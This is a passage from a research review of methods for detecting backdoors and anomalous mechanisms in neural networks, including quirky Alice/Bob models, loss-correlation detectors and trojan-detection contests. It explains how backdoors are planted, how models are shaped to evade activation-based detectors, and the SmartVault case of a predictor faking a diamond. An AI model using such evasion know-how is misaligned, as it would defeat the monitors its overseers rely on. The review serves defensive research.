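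Two other methods did badly. One was a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, in the hope that Bob's answers would resemble misconceptions. It averaged only 0.64. The other added the words "one answer is No" after each question, repeated the question, and measured how much the model's answer changed. It averaged 0.51, about chance.

### Scores for clusters and for batches

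Mahalanobis distance treats the trusted activations as a single cluster, but they may form several. If "true" answers produce activations near −5 and "false" answers produce activations near 5, the mean is 0. A new input with an activation of 0 gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although no trusted input is near it. Local outlier factor avoids this by comparing how crowded the trusted points are around the new input with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. The input at 0 is far from both clusters, so it gets a high score.

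These are online scores, since they judge each input using only the trusted set. The best offline score was quantum entropy, which Erik Jenner suggested adapting from SPECTRE, a defence against backdoors. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction, then looks for directions in which the untrusted batch varies more than the trusted data. The score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

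A calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose the rescaled activations have 1,000 independent directions, and an anomaly shifts them by 5 in just one. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The anomaly adds 25 on average, so a detector that uses this distance reaches an AUROC of about 0.65. But if half of a large batch is anomalous, the batch has a variance of about 7.25 in the affected direction and about 1 in the others. A detector that finds this direction and measures distance along it alone gets an AUROC above 0.999.

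The advantage depends on the anomalies being common and alike. If they made up only 1% of the batch, the variance in that direction would be about 1.25, which would be hard to distinguish from chance variation across 1,000 directions unless the batch were very large. If every anomaly shifted a different direction, none would stand out. EleutherAI's test sets suit offline detection well because Bob appears often and has a single faulty rule per dataset.

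### What worked on Mistral, and what didn't

Mahalanobis distance on plain activations had the best online average, 0.87, after the team combined scores from all layers. Quantum entropy on activations had the best offline average, 0.94. But few individual datasets had scores close to these averages. The table also includes one of the strongest attribution-based detectors, which used local outlier factor.

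| Dataset | Activations, Mahalanobis (online) | Attribution, local outlier factor (online) | Activations, quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| City population | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Hemisphere | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
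| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Language inference (NLI) | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The method was almost perfect on six datasets and poor on three. Combining layers helped a lot. On the population questions, single layers averaged only 0.64, but their combined score separated the two characters completely.

On SciQ, the data caused part of the problem. The correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so a detector could learn that "true" is normal. When Alice and Bob disagree about a hard question, Alice usually says "false" and Bob "true", so that detector would rank Alice as the anomaly. Consistent with this explanation, one probe-shift detector had an AUROC of only 0.08 on the questions where the characters disagreed, so it almost always ranked them the wrong way round.

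But this can't be the whole explanation. Johnston and colleagues report that the population questions were even more lopsided, with Alice's easy answers all "true" and her hard ones all "false". Yet Mahalanobis distance worked perfectly there. Perhaps the difference between Alice and Bob on that dataset was large enough to outweigh the change in answers.

In the sentiment task, the model says whether a review is positive or negative, while Bob looks for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones. When EleutherAI plotted the activations, normal and anomalous inputs didn't visibly separate in a middle layer and separated only slightly in a late one. The increase from 0.69 online to 0.98 offline suggests that the two kinds of input did differ, but that the difference was small compared with other variation between reviews. Many attribution-based detectors did worse than chance on this dataset,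 and the team doesn't explain why.

In the NLI task, the model has to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob goes by whether the second sentence contains a word like "not". Activations did little better than chance here, but the effects of the attention heads gave 0.94. EleutherAI mentions that this could happen in general if a model works out both Alice's and Bob's answers for every prompt and chooses between them only at the end. The activations would then look much the same for both characters, but different activations would determine the output.

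A little evidence suggests that the model chooses between Alice and Bob in its late layers. The team swapped activations between Alice and Bob versions of the same prompt and found that a single connection between the last two layers played a large part in switching characters on several datasets. A detector couldn't have found this connection the same way, because the experiment needs known examples of Bob.

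Combining activations and effects didn't help overall, even though they failed on different datasets. Putting both into one list lowered the NLI score to 0.47, compared with 0.91 for the effects alone. A layer has thousands of activations but only one effect per head, so the activations may have outweighed the effects. Averaging the two detectors' anomaly scores instead kept the NLI score at 0.91, but the average across all datasets was 0.84, below that of activations alone.

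EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the new attribution-based methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. This is disappointing for the idea that looking at mechanisms should help, though it did help on NLI. Someone using such a detector wouldn't know in advance whether their dataset was one where it helps.

The team also tried these methods on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of around 0.8 in a standard classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such attacks. An attribution-based detector did slightly better than chance on the second classifier. Nobody checked whether an attacker could also design the images to evade the detector.

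### The same detectors on a second model

Trying many detectors on one model risks choosing those that happen to suit it, so EleutherAI held back a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, until it had stopped trying new methods. Results on Llama, reported in EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* and the 2025 paper by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, were much worse. Quantum entropy averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The 0.82 comes from the paper and is lower than the figure in the earlier post.

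The table shows the best online detector for each dataset. This overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because choosing the best detector requires knowing which inputs are anomalous.

| Dataset | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic datasets | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City population | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Language inference (NLI) | 0.96 | 0.56 |
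| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Some of these failures stem from the models rather than the detectors. Johnston and colleagues measured how "quirky" each model was by switching the name in a prompt and checking how far the model's answers moved towards the other character's. On the hard hemisphere, NLI and SciQ questions, Llama had not properly learned to distinguish the characters, so there was little or no anomalous behaviour to detect. Those datasets also lower Llama's averages.

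The detectors' poor results on population and sentiment are harder to excuse, because Llama did answer differently for Alice and Bob on both, though less confidently than Mistral. On population, the best online detector's score fell from 0.99 to 0.58, and the quantum entropy score fell from 1.00 to 0.54. EleutherAI concluded that these methods might not reliably detect anomalous behaviour that matters in practice.

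### How far apart the two characters are

The team found that one measurement accounted for most of the difference between success and failure. For each layer, they took the average activations for Alice, $\mu^{\text{Alice}}$, and for Bob, $\mu^{\text{Bob}}$, and compared the squared distance between them with the total variance of the activations:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu^{\text{Alice}} - \mu^{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

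Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix for both characters' test questions together, and $\text{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the activations' variances. Detectors rarely did well when $S$ was below 0.01 and rarely did badly when it was above 0.1, with SciQ as the main exception. In the example with 1,000 directions, $S$ is about 0.025, between those two values. Llama had lower separation than Mistral.

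Unsurprisingly, a distance-based detector works when the two groups are far apart. More worryingly, the model's behaviour gives little indication of whether they are. The same measure calculated on the model's outputs explained only about 9% of the variation in $S$. A model can change its answers a lot while its activations hardly move relative to everything else they represent. Calculating $S$ also requires knowing which inputs are Bob's, so it can be used to explain a failure but not to predict one.

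Johnston and colleagues suggest that models trained on more text might be harder to monitor, since Llama was the more capable of the two. They also cite earlier work that found the opposite, that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend.

### Looking for better features

If the anomaly is small compared with ordinary variation, describing the activations differently can make it easier to see. The team tried two ways of doing this on Llama.

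The first was a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few features at a time, which is a form of sparse dictionary learning. The team used a "top-k" version, which enforces this limit directly instead of adding a penalty during training. As *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains, each feature should ideally correspond to a single concept. A detector can then count the features that are active on the new input but were never active on any trusted one. The team also tried the diagonal Mahalanobis distance on the features.

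The second was a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from a complicated distribution to a simple one. If activations don't follow a Gaussian, the flow can map them to a distribution with a known shape, where it is easy to calculate how improbable a point is.

| Features of Llama 3.1 8B | Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Local outlier factor | 0.76 |
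| Raw activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Number of new features | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.73 |
| Normalizing flow | Mahalanobis distance | 0.74 |
| Normalizing flow | Improbability under the flow | 0.58 |

Neither the flow nor the sparse autoencoder improved on the raw activations. The flow's own probabilities did badly, perhaps because the team trained the flow on the original model, and fine-tuning or the unusual prompts then shifted the activations. The sparse autoencoder also came from the original model, so it may have had no separate feature for whatever the fine-tuning added. One could look for inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs unusually badly, which might indicate a missing feature.

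Sparse features could still be useful after an alarm because people can investigate the newly active features, whereas a large Mahalanobis distance alone does not indicate the cause.

The activation-based detectors also tended to do well and badly on the same datasets and layers. The AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of local outlier factor on the same activations, and at 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse features. Johnston and colleagues think that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. If so, a more sophisticated statistic is unlikely to help much. The correlation with an attribution-based detector was only 0.60. In quite a few cases, activations did no better than chance but attribution did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common.

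They conclude that "no detector is effective across all models and tasks". They think these methods may be useful as weak detectors when the stakes are low, but warn that the tasks are artificial and that performance on real ones could fall to chance. EleutherAI stopped prioritizing the work and said it might return if it found a significantly new approach.

### Comparing groups of inputs

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses fine-tuning to match a suspect model's activations, then measures the differences that remain. It scores groups of inputs instead of single ones. In all eight backdoored models it tested, the group containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the harmless groups. The score also rose early in the backdoor's training, before the backdoor worked.

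These results look far better than EleutherAI's, but the task is different. Averaging over a group removes much of the random variation that hides a small shift. With 100 independent inputs, the average varies a tenth as much as a single input does. This only helps if someone has already put enough inputs with the trigger into the same group. That could work for auditing a model before release, but it would help much less with a single attempt to steal a diamond, where the detector has to judge one plan by itself.

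All these methods also assume that an unusual mechanism detectably changes the activations. Keenan and colleagues point out that an attacker can design inputs that trigger harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal. A better distance measure doesn't remove this weakness, so they instead measure whether small changes to the model's weights affect its output on a new input in the same way as its outputs on trusted inputs.

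## Measuring whether trusted examples account for an output

Detectors that rely on activations can miss behaviour that someone has shaped to look normal inside a model, so Keenan and colleagues compare inputs by the weights each one depends on. They slightly change the model's weights many times and record its loss on each input, measured against its original output. A new input's loss should rise and fall with the losses on the trusted examples if it relies on the same mechanism, and move independently if it relies on a hidden one.

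### From influence functions to matching losses

The method is based on influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. This avoids having to retrain the model to find out. The influence of example $i$ on some quantity $\phi$, such as the loss on another example, is

$$\text{IF}(i, \phi) = -\nabla \phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(w^*)$$

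Here $w^*$ is the list of trained weights and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The gradients measure how $\phi$ and $\ell_i$ change when the weights change slightly. The Hessian matrix $H$ measures curvature, or how steeply the total training loss rises as the weights move away from $w^*$ in each direction. If example $i$ counts for more in the total loss, the weights shift to reduce its loss, and they shift furthest in directions where the curvature is low.

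The formula is hard to use on a neural network. $H$ has a row and a column for every weight, and it usually has no inverse, because some changes to the weights don't affect the loss. A common fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the matrix altogether. They consider many sets of weights close to $w^*$ instead of $w^*$ alone, and the influence then becomes a covariance:

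$$\text{BIF}(i, \phi) = -\text{Cov}_w\big(\ell_i(w), \phi(w)\big)$$

The minus sign is there because giving an example more weight lowers its own loss and any losses that are positively correlated with it. Under simplifying assumptions, the largest term in this covariance is the damped influence function.

The weights come from a distribution that favours a low loss and stays near the trained model:

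$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

A larger $\beta$ makes weights with high loss less likely to be sampled, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the weights closer to $w^*$. To draw samples, a program repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the loss on a random batch of examples, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$ and adds random noise.

Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining a small image classifier on different subsets of its data. The method predicted the effects of these changes about as well as the leading approximation of the older formula. It did worse on a language model with 14 million parameters, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling the weights. They also say that nobody yet rigorously understands how to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

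For anomaly detection, losses that move together must also be a sign that examples share a mechanism. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested this in *The Loss Kernel* on a small transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97. The losses on an addition problem and a division problem usually had a covariance close to zero, while pairs from the same task often had much larger covariances. The researchers would expect this if the model used a separate mechanism for each task, but they didn't understand the model well enough to confirm that it did. The two tasks also used different input symbols, so the inputs were easy to tell apart. In a large image classifier, the images with the most correlated losses often shared a colour, texture or shape, so some of the correlation may come from images looking alike.

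### Scoring an input against the trusted set

Keenan and colleagues make two changes to turn influence into a detector. They compare the new input with trusted examples instead of training examples, and they calculate its loss using the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. If a trigger makes a model label a picture of a frog "airplane", the detector has to measure what the "airplane" output depends on, which the loss for "frog" would not show.

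Here is a made-up example with four sets of nudged weights:

| Weights | Loss on a trusted airplane | Loss on a new airplane | Loss on a frog with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The new airplane's losses have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted airplane, while the frog's losses have a correlation of 0. The detector calculates such a correlation for every example $z$ in the trusted set $D$ and combines them into one score:

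$$\text{score}(x) = \underset{z \in D}{\text{Agg}}\ \text{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z; w),\ \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the original model's prediction for $x$, and Agg is a rule for combining the correlations. A low score is suspicious. The team prefers correlation to covariance because anomalous inputs often have losses that vary a lot, which can dominate a covariance.

The simplest rule takes the mean over all trusted examples, but this can hide a good match with a small group. Suppose the trusted set has ten equally common classes, and a normal airplane has a correlation of 0.6 with other airplanes and 0 with everything else. Its mean is 0.06, so a triggered image with a correlation of 0.1 with every class would look more normal. For image classifiers, the team also tries a "class-clustered" rule, which takes the mean within each class and keeps the highest. The normal airplane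 then scores 0.6 and the triggered image 0.1. The language model experiments use the plain mean, which could make a normal mechanism look anomalous if only a few trusted examples share it.

A third version keeps the class-clustered rule but replaces correlation with concordance, which also falls if the values in two series differ in size. In the table, the new airplane's losses are always twice those of the trusted one, so their concordance is only 0.4 despite perfect correlation. Accounting for size can help because losses on triggered images tend to rise more when the weights change.

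### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues also offer a geometric argument for why hidden mechanisms should stand out. In a model with only two weights, the trusted loss might have a curvature of 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Moving the first weight by 0.1 would then raise the trusted loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount would raise it by only 0.00005. The first direction is called "sharp" and the second "flat". Hiding a mechanism in the first weight would damage the model's ordinary performance, and somebody would probably notice, so a stealthy mechanism should use the second.

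If the sampled weights roughly follow a Gaussian, the covariance between two losses is approximately

$$\nabla \ell(z)^\top (\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} \nabla \ell(x)$$

where $H$ is now the Hessian of the trusted loss and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the trusted loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the hidden mechanism's loss has the gradient (0, 1), the covariance is zero and the detector can separate them.

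Real gradients won't separate so neatly. Suppose the trusted example has the gradient (1, 0.1), a normal new input has (1, −0.1), and an input that uses the hidden mechanism has (0.1, 1). Whether the detector works then depends heavily on $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

| Correlation with the trusted example | $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | $\beta = 100$, $\gamma = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 0.00 | 0.96 |
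| Hidden mechanism | 0.71 | 0.21 |

With the first settings, the variance of the sampled weights is 100 times larger in the flat direction than in the sharp one. The gradients' small components in the flat direction then count too much, so the detector ranks the two inputs in the wrong order. With the second settings, the variance is only twice as large and the ranking is right. This fits the team's finding that every version of the detector did well on one image classifier when $\gamma$ was above 1,000.

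To check the argument, the team trained a network with about 12,500 weights to recognise small images of digits, then planted a backdoor in it. They could calculate this network's full curvature. For normal images, the 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the gradient's squared length, while for triggered images, it took 1,605. The triggered images therefore depended more on flatter directions, but those 1,605 directions are only the sharpest 13%. The team also derived a quantity that, under some simplifying assumptions, has to exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and it came to 1.15. They say that larger models may have different properties.

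The detector measures which weights an output depends on, but the argument that a hidden mechanism must sit in flat directions is based on which weights someone can change without causing visible damage. A mechanism can use the weights behind normal behaviour without changing them. For example, the SmartVault's predictor might use the same weights to draw a picture of a diamond on a screen as to draw a real diamond. The loss on a theft would then partly follow the trusted losses, to a degree that depends on how much computation the two cases share.

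Honest mechanisms can also sit in flat directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed low-curvature parts of the weights from three layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, then measured how much of its performance remained:

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
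| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but incorrectly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but hardly changed on the most common kinds of fact.

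Merullo and colleagues explain that a single memorised example may depend very strongly on a few directions, but those directions differ between examples, so each direction looks flat on average. The same could be true of any rarely used skill. A detector might therefore flag a correct answer about an obscure company because few trusted examples depend on the same weights. Adding more such questions to the trusted set should help with the common kinds, but the set can't include every rare fact.

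### Results on backdoored image classifiers

The largest test used 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets, all with the same type of 18-layer classifier. In each case, the attacker had tampered with 5% of the training data. Keenan and colleagues measured success by the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}$$

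Here $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{accuracy}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, while one that cuts the attack's success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% has a DER of 0.935.

The concordance version averaged 0.93. STRIP, the best of the seven existing defences, averaged 0.83. It blends each image with clean ones and checks how uncertain the prediction becomes.

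| Dataset | STRIP | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

All three versions beat STRIP overall, but none was best on every dataset. On one Tiny-ImageNet attack, two of them scored 0.50, no better than having no defence. An offline version, which also uses correlations between the test images, averaged 0.97.

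These are best-case figures, because the team chose the threshold that gave the highest DER in each case. They did the same for STRIP. Someone who didn't know which images had triggers would have to set the threshold another way, such as by accepting a 5% false positive rate on the trusted set.

When the attacker had tampered with just 0.1% of the training data, the best online version had an average DER of 0.63, and the strongest existing defence averaged 0.59. Weak attacks may explain part of this drop, because even a perfect defence has a DER of 0.6 against an attack that succeeds 20% of the time.

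### Results on language models

The team used two language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They compared their method with four activation-based detectors, including two that use Mahalanobis distance. The table gives AUROCs at the end of the backdoor training.

| Model and backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Mean loss correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, fixed phrase | 0.97 | 1.00 |
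| Llama, fixed phrase | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, a user's profession | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma, shaped to look normal inside | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The new method also did well earlier in training, when the model had learned the backdoor less thoroughly. After 1,024 training examples, it scored 0.999 on Gemma's fixed-phrase backdoor, while the best activation-based detector scored 0.83.

The result on the last model in the table is encouraging, but that model's behaviour was shaped to evade a detector that uses activations. Nobody tested a model whose behaviour was shaped to evade a detector that uses loss correlations.

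A bigger problem is that every trigger made the model give the same short, hostile reply, which a person could detect by reading it. The detector's score depends on the loss for the words in the reply, so the detector may be responding to an unusual output rather than to an unusual mechanism behind an ordinary output.

The team also tested a quirky model from EleutherAI on addition, and an offline version separated the two characters, Alice and Bob, perfectly. Both characters answer "True" or "False", so an unusual output can't explain the result. But EleutherAI's activation-based detectors had also been almost perfect on addition, so the harder datasets, such as language inference and science questions, would be a better test. The team didn't try the version where the trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard.

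### Unfamiliar and adversarial images

In a preliminary test on a classifier without a backdoor, the offline version detected adversarial images with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 across four attacks. In another test, a single classifier processed normal, triggered, adversarial and out-of-distribution images, and their losses formed separate groups.

The method was competitive with existing ones on a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution images, but not consistently better. The online version scored 0.87 on images similar to the normal data (CIFAR-10) and 0.90 on very different images, while a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.91 and 0.93. For this test, the team measured changes in the model's whole output distribution, because a model's label for an unfamiliar image is often uncertain.

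This benchmark counts every unfamiliar image as an anomaly, even if the model processes it with its usual mechanism, so a high score is not clear evidence that a method works for mechanistic anomaly detection.

### How much trusted data and computation it needs

Most of the image experiments used 2,500 trusted images for comparison and another 2,500 for sampling the weights. On one CIFAR-10 model, the class-clustered version had an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 comparison images, and adding more than 250 made little difference. The language experiments used 313 trusted examples for comparison and 4,096 clean ones for sampling.

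Keenan and colleagues also put some triggered images into the trusted set. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the mean version and from 0.997 to 0.88 for the class-clustered version. The class-clustered score may have fallen further because the model gives all triggered images the same label, which would concentrate them in one class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect.

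The main practical drawback is the cost. Each trusted example and each new input has to go through the model once for every sampled set of weights. On one H100 graphics processor, the times were:

| Model | Sets of weights | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 2,000 | 0.12 seconds |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1,000 | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1,000 | 26 seconds |

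The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per input on Gemma. Using about 250 sets of weights seems to be enough for the image classifier and would cut its time to around 15 milliseconds.

These times are averages over large batches that shared one sampling run. If inputs arrive one at a time, a detector has to repeat the sampling or store the sampled weights. A thousand full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 16 terabytes at two bytes per weight. So although the method can work online, it would be hard to run on every response of a large model.

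The team suggests first screening inputs with an activation-based detector, which needs less computation, and running the new method only on suspicious ones. This would save a lot of computation but give up the new method's main advantage, because it would never receive a bad input that looks normal to the first detector.

### Other detectors that use weights or training data

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a closely related detector that wasn't among the seven defences in the image comparison. The detector multiplies the parameters of a classifier's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, by a factor such as 1.5, starting with the last of these layers and gradually including earlier ones. This made backdoored classifiers less confident about normal images but left them almost as confident about triggered ones. The detector flags an image if the classifier's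 average confidence in the label it originally predicted stays high.

This seems to conflict with Keenan's finding that losses on triggered images tend to rise more when the weights change. But Hou and colleagues scale the weights in a particular way, which they argue eventually pushes normal images towards the attacker's chosen label. Triggered images already have that label. The detector worked against 13 attacks, but it looks for a specific sign of a backdoor and doesn't compare inputs with trusted examples. There is no reason to expect the same sign from other unusual mechanisms.

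*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses attribution to find the triggered examples in the training data. It relies on "datamodels", which predict a model's output on an input $z$ from the examples in its training set $S'$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

Each $w_{z,i}$ is the estimated effect of including example $i$. The method can use these estimates to search for the feature that most strongly affects the model's predictions, on the assumption that this feature is the backdoor. This could help a developer clean a dataset before training, but it requires the training data, which the defender in Keenan's setting doesn't have.

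## Backdoor detection as a test

Someone who downloads a model can look for a backdoor before using it, or use it and check each input as it arrives. Christiano explains in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 proposal that checking inputs should be far easier, because the defender sees the attack and only has to recognise it. Someone who inspects a model "at rest" has to work out whether it has a backdoor without seeing the attack, or construct a trigger themselves.

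Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{22}$ different five-token triggers. A run-time detector only has to check the trigger that arrives, while the backdoor's mechanism is active. However, it raises the alarm only after the attack has begun, whereas a successful scan would stop people from using the model at all.

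Christiano likes backdoors as a test because they give even a tiny model two clearly different mechanisms, which any method of mechanistic anomaly detection ought to tell apart. He suggests a harder version in which the defender has to commit to a detector before the attacker chooses how to plant the backdoor. If defenders reliably won, he would count that as meaningful evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. But he considers backdoors much more artificial than the problem of telling a real diamond from a faked picture of one.

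### Scanning image classifiers

Two public contests tested how well people could inspect models that were not in use. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 contest, which used image classifiers. The triggers for the trojans, or backdoors, were small patches of random pixels or random patterns blended into the whole image, and each one made its network output a fixed label. To make the trojans harder to find, the organisers started from clean networks and penalised changes that made them look different from other clean networks.

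For the main detection task, the competition's organizers trained 3,000 networks and put trojans in half of them. Entrants received 1,000 networks labeled as trojaned or clean, and the final ranking used a different 1,000.

| Task | Measure | Winner | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a network has a trojan | AUROC | 0.9998 | 0.737 |
| Predict which label the trigger produces | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
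| Locate the trigger patch | Overlap with the true patch | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Plant trojans that evade detectors | Highest AUROC among three detectors (lower is better) | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| Detect evasive trojans (final round) | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.603 |

The winners could nearly always tell that a network had a trojan and which label it produced, but they were much worse at finding the trigger. The overlap score is the area the predicted and true patches share, divided by the area either covers. For two patches of equal size, a score of 28.4% means about 44% of each patch overlaps the other.

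The labelled networks probably helped a lot, because entrants could use them to train a classifier to recognise this kind of trojan. Someone who downloads a single model doesn't have a thousand examples of the same attack to train on.

In the evasion task, the best entry reduced three known detectors to chance. The organisers then used another of the top three entries to make 1,000 new networks for a final round. The baseline detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on these networks, but two teams scored 1.000. So a trojan that defeats known detectors may still be easy for a new one to find. However, the defenders moved last, the reverse of Christiano's game, so the result doesn't show how their detectors would do against an attacker who had studied them.

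### Recovering triggers from a language model

The 2023 contest moved to language models and required entrants to find the actual triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) describe it from the participants' side in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. The organisers fine-tuned a model to produce 100 target strings, such as a harmful computer command, and planted ten triggers for each. Entrants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. The contest had two versions, one using a model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other a model with 6.9 billion.

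Half of the score was recall, which measures how closely the guesses match the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the organisers found the closest guess and used a measure called BLEU to score how many short runs of words they shared. Recall is the average of these scores. The other half was the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), which measures how closely the model's output matches the target when given a guess as input.

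The winning team had a REASR of 0.987 and a recall of 0.167. Its guesses almost always produced the target but hardly resembled the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17, because they share some words with the planted ones by chance. Another participant's account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), puts the random baseline at 0.14, which is 0.027 below the winner's recall.

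The winning method searched for a string that makes the model produce the target. It repeatedly used gradients to suggest replacements for each token, tested a random selection and kept the best. But many strings can make a language model produce a given output, and the planted trigger needn't be the most effective one. When Maloyan and colleagues started a search from a planted trigger, it easily found better strings nearby. They tried several other objectives, but none singled out the planted triggers.

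One team found that searching for a trigger went much faster when the search started from a known trigger for an unrelated target. This suggests that the planted triggers had something in common inside the model, even though the texts were unrelated.

Real defenders would have a harder task, because they might not know any of the triggers or which harmful outputs to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a version in which the defender knows the bad behaviour and the trigger has a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than being an arbitrary string. They learned changes to the model's activations that produce the behaviour, then compared them with features from a sparse autoencoder to work out what the changes mean. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 contest to recover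 triggers from models that forecast time series.

### What TrojAI found

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a much larger programme called TrojAI in 2019. It focused on inspecting finished models, because organisations often use models from outside suppliers and can't check how they were trained. It began with detecting trojans, and a second phase from 2022 added more kinds of AI and attempts at removal.

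*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but in large models the signs of a trojan become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the trojan. It takes far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

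Trigger inversion can also find triggers that nobody planted. A model may learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". They are real weaknesses, but they make it harder to tell a sabotaged model from a flawed one. The same problem arose in the 2023 contest, where most of the strings that entrants found worked even though nobody had planted them.

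Methods that worked for one kind of model often failed on another, and nobody found a way to be certain that a trojan had been completely removed. Reese and colleagues describe trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They recommend combining checks before deployment with filters and monitoring while the model runs, rather than relying on scanning alone.

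### Searching a model's memory

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a way to make the search much smaller in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the training examples that planted the backdoor, and often recite them.

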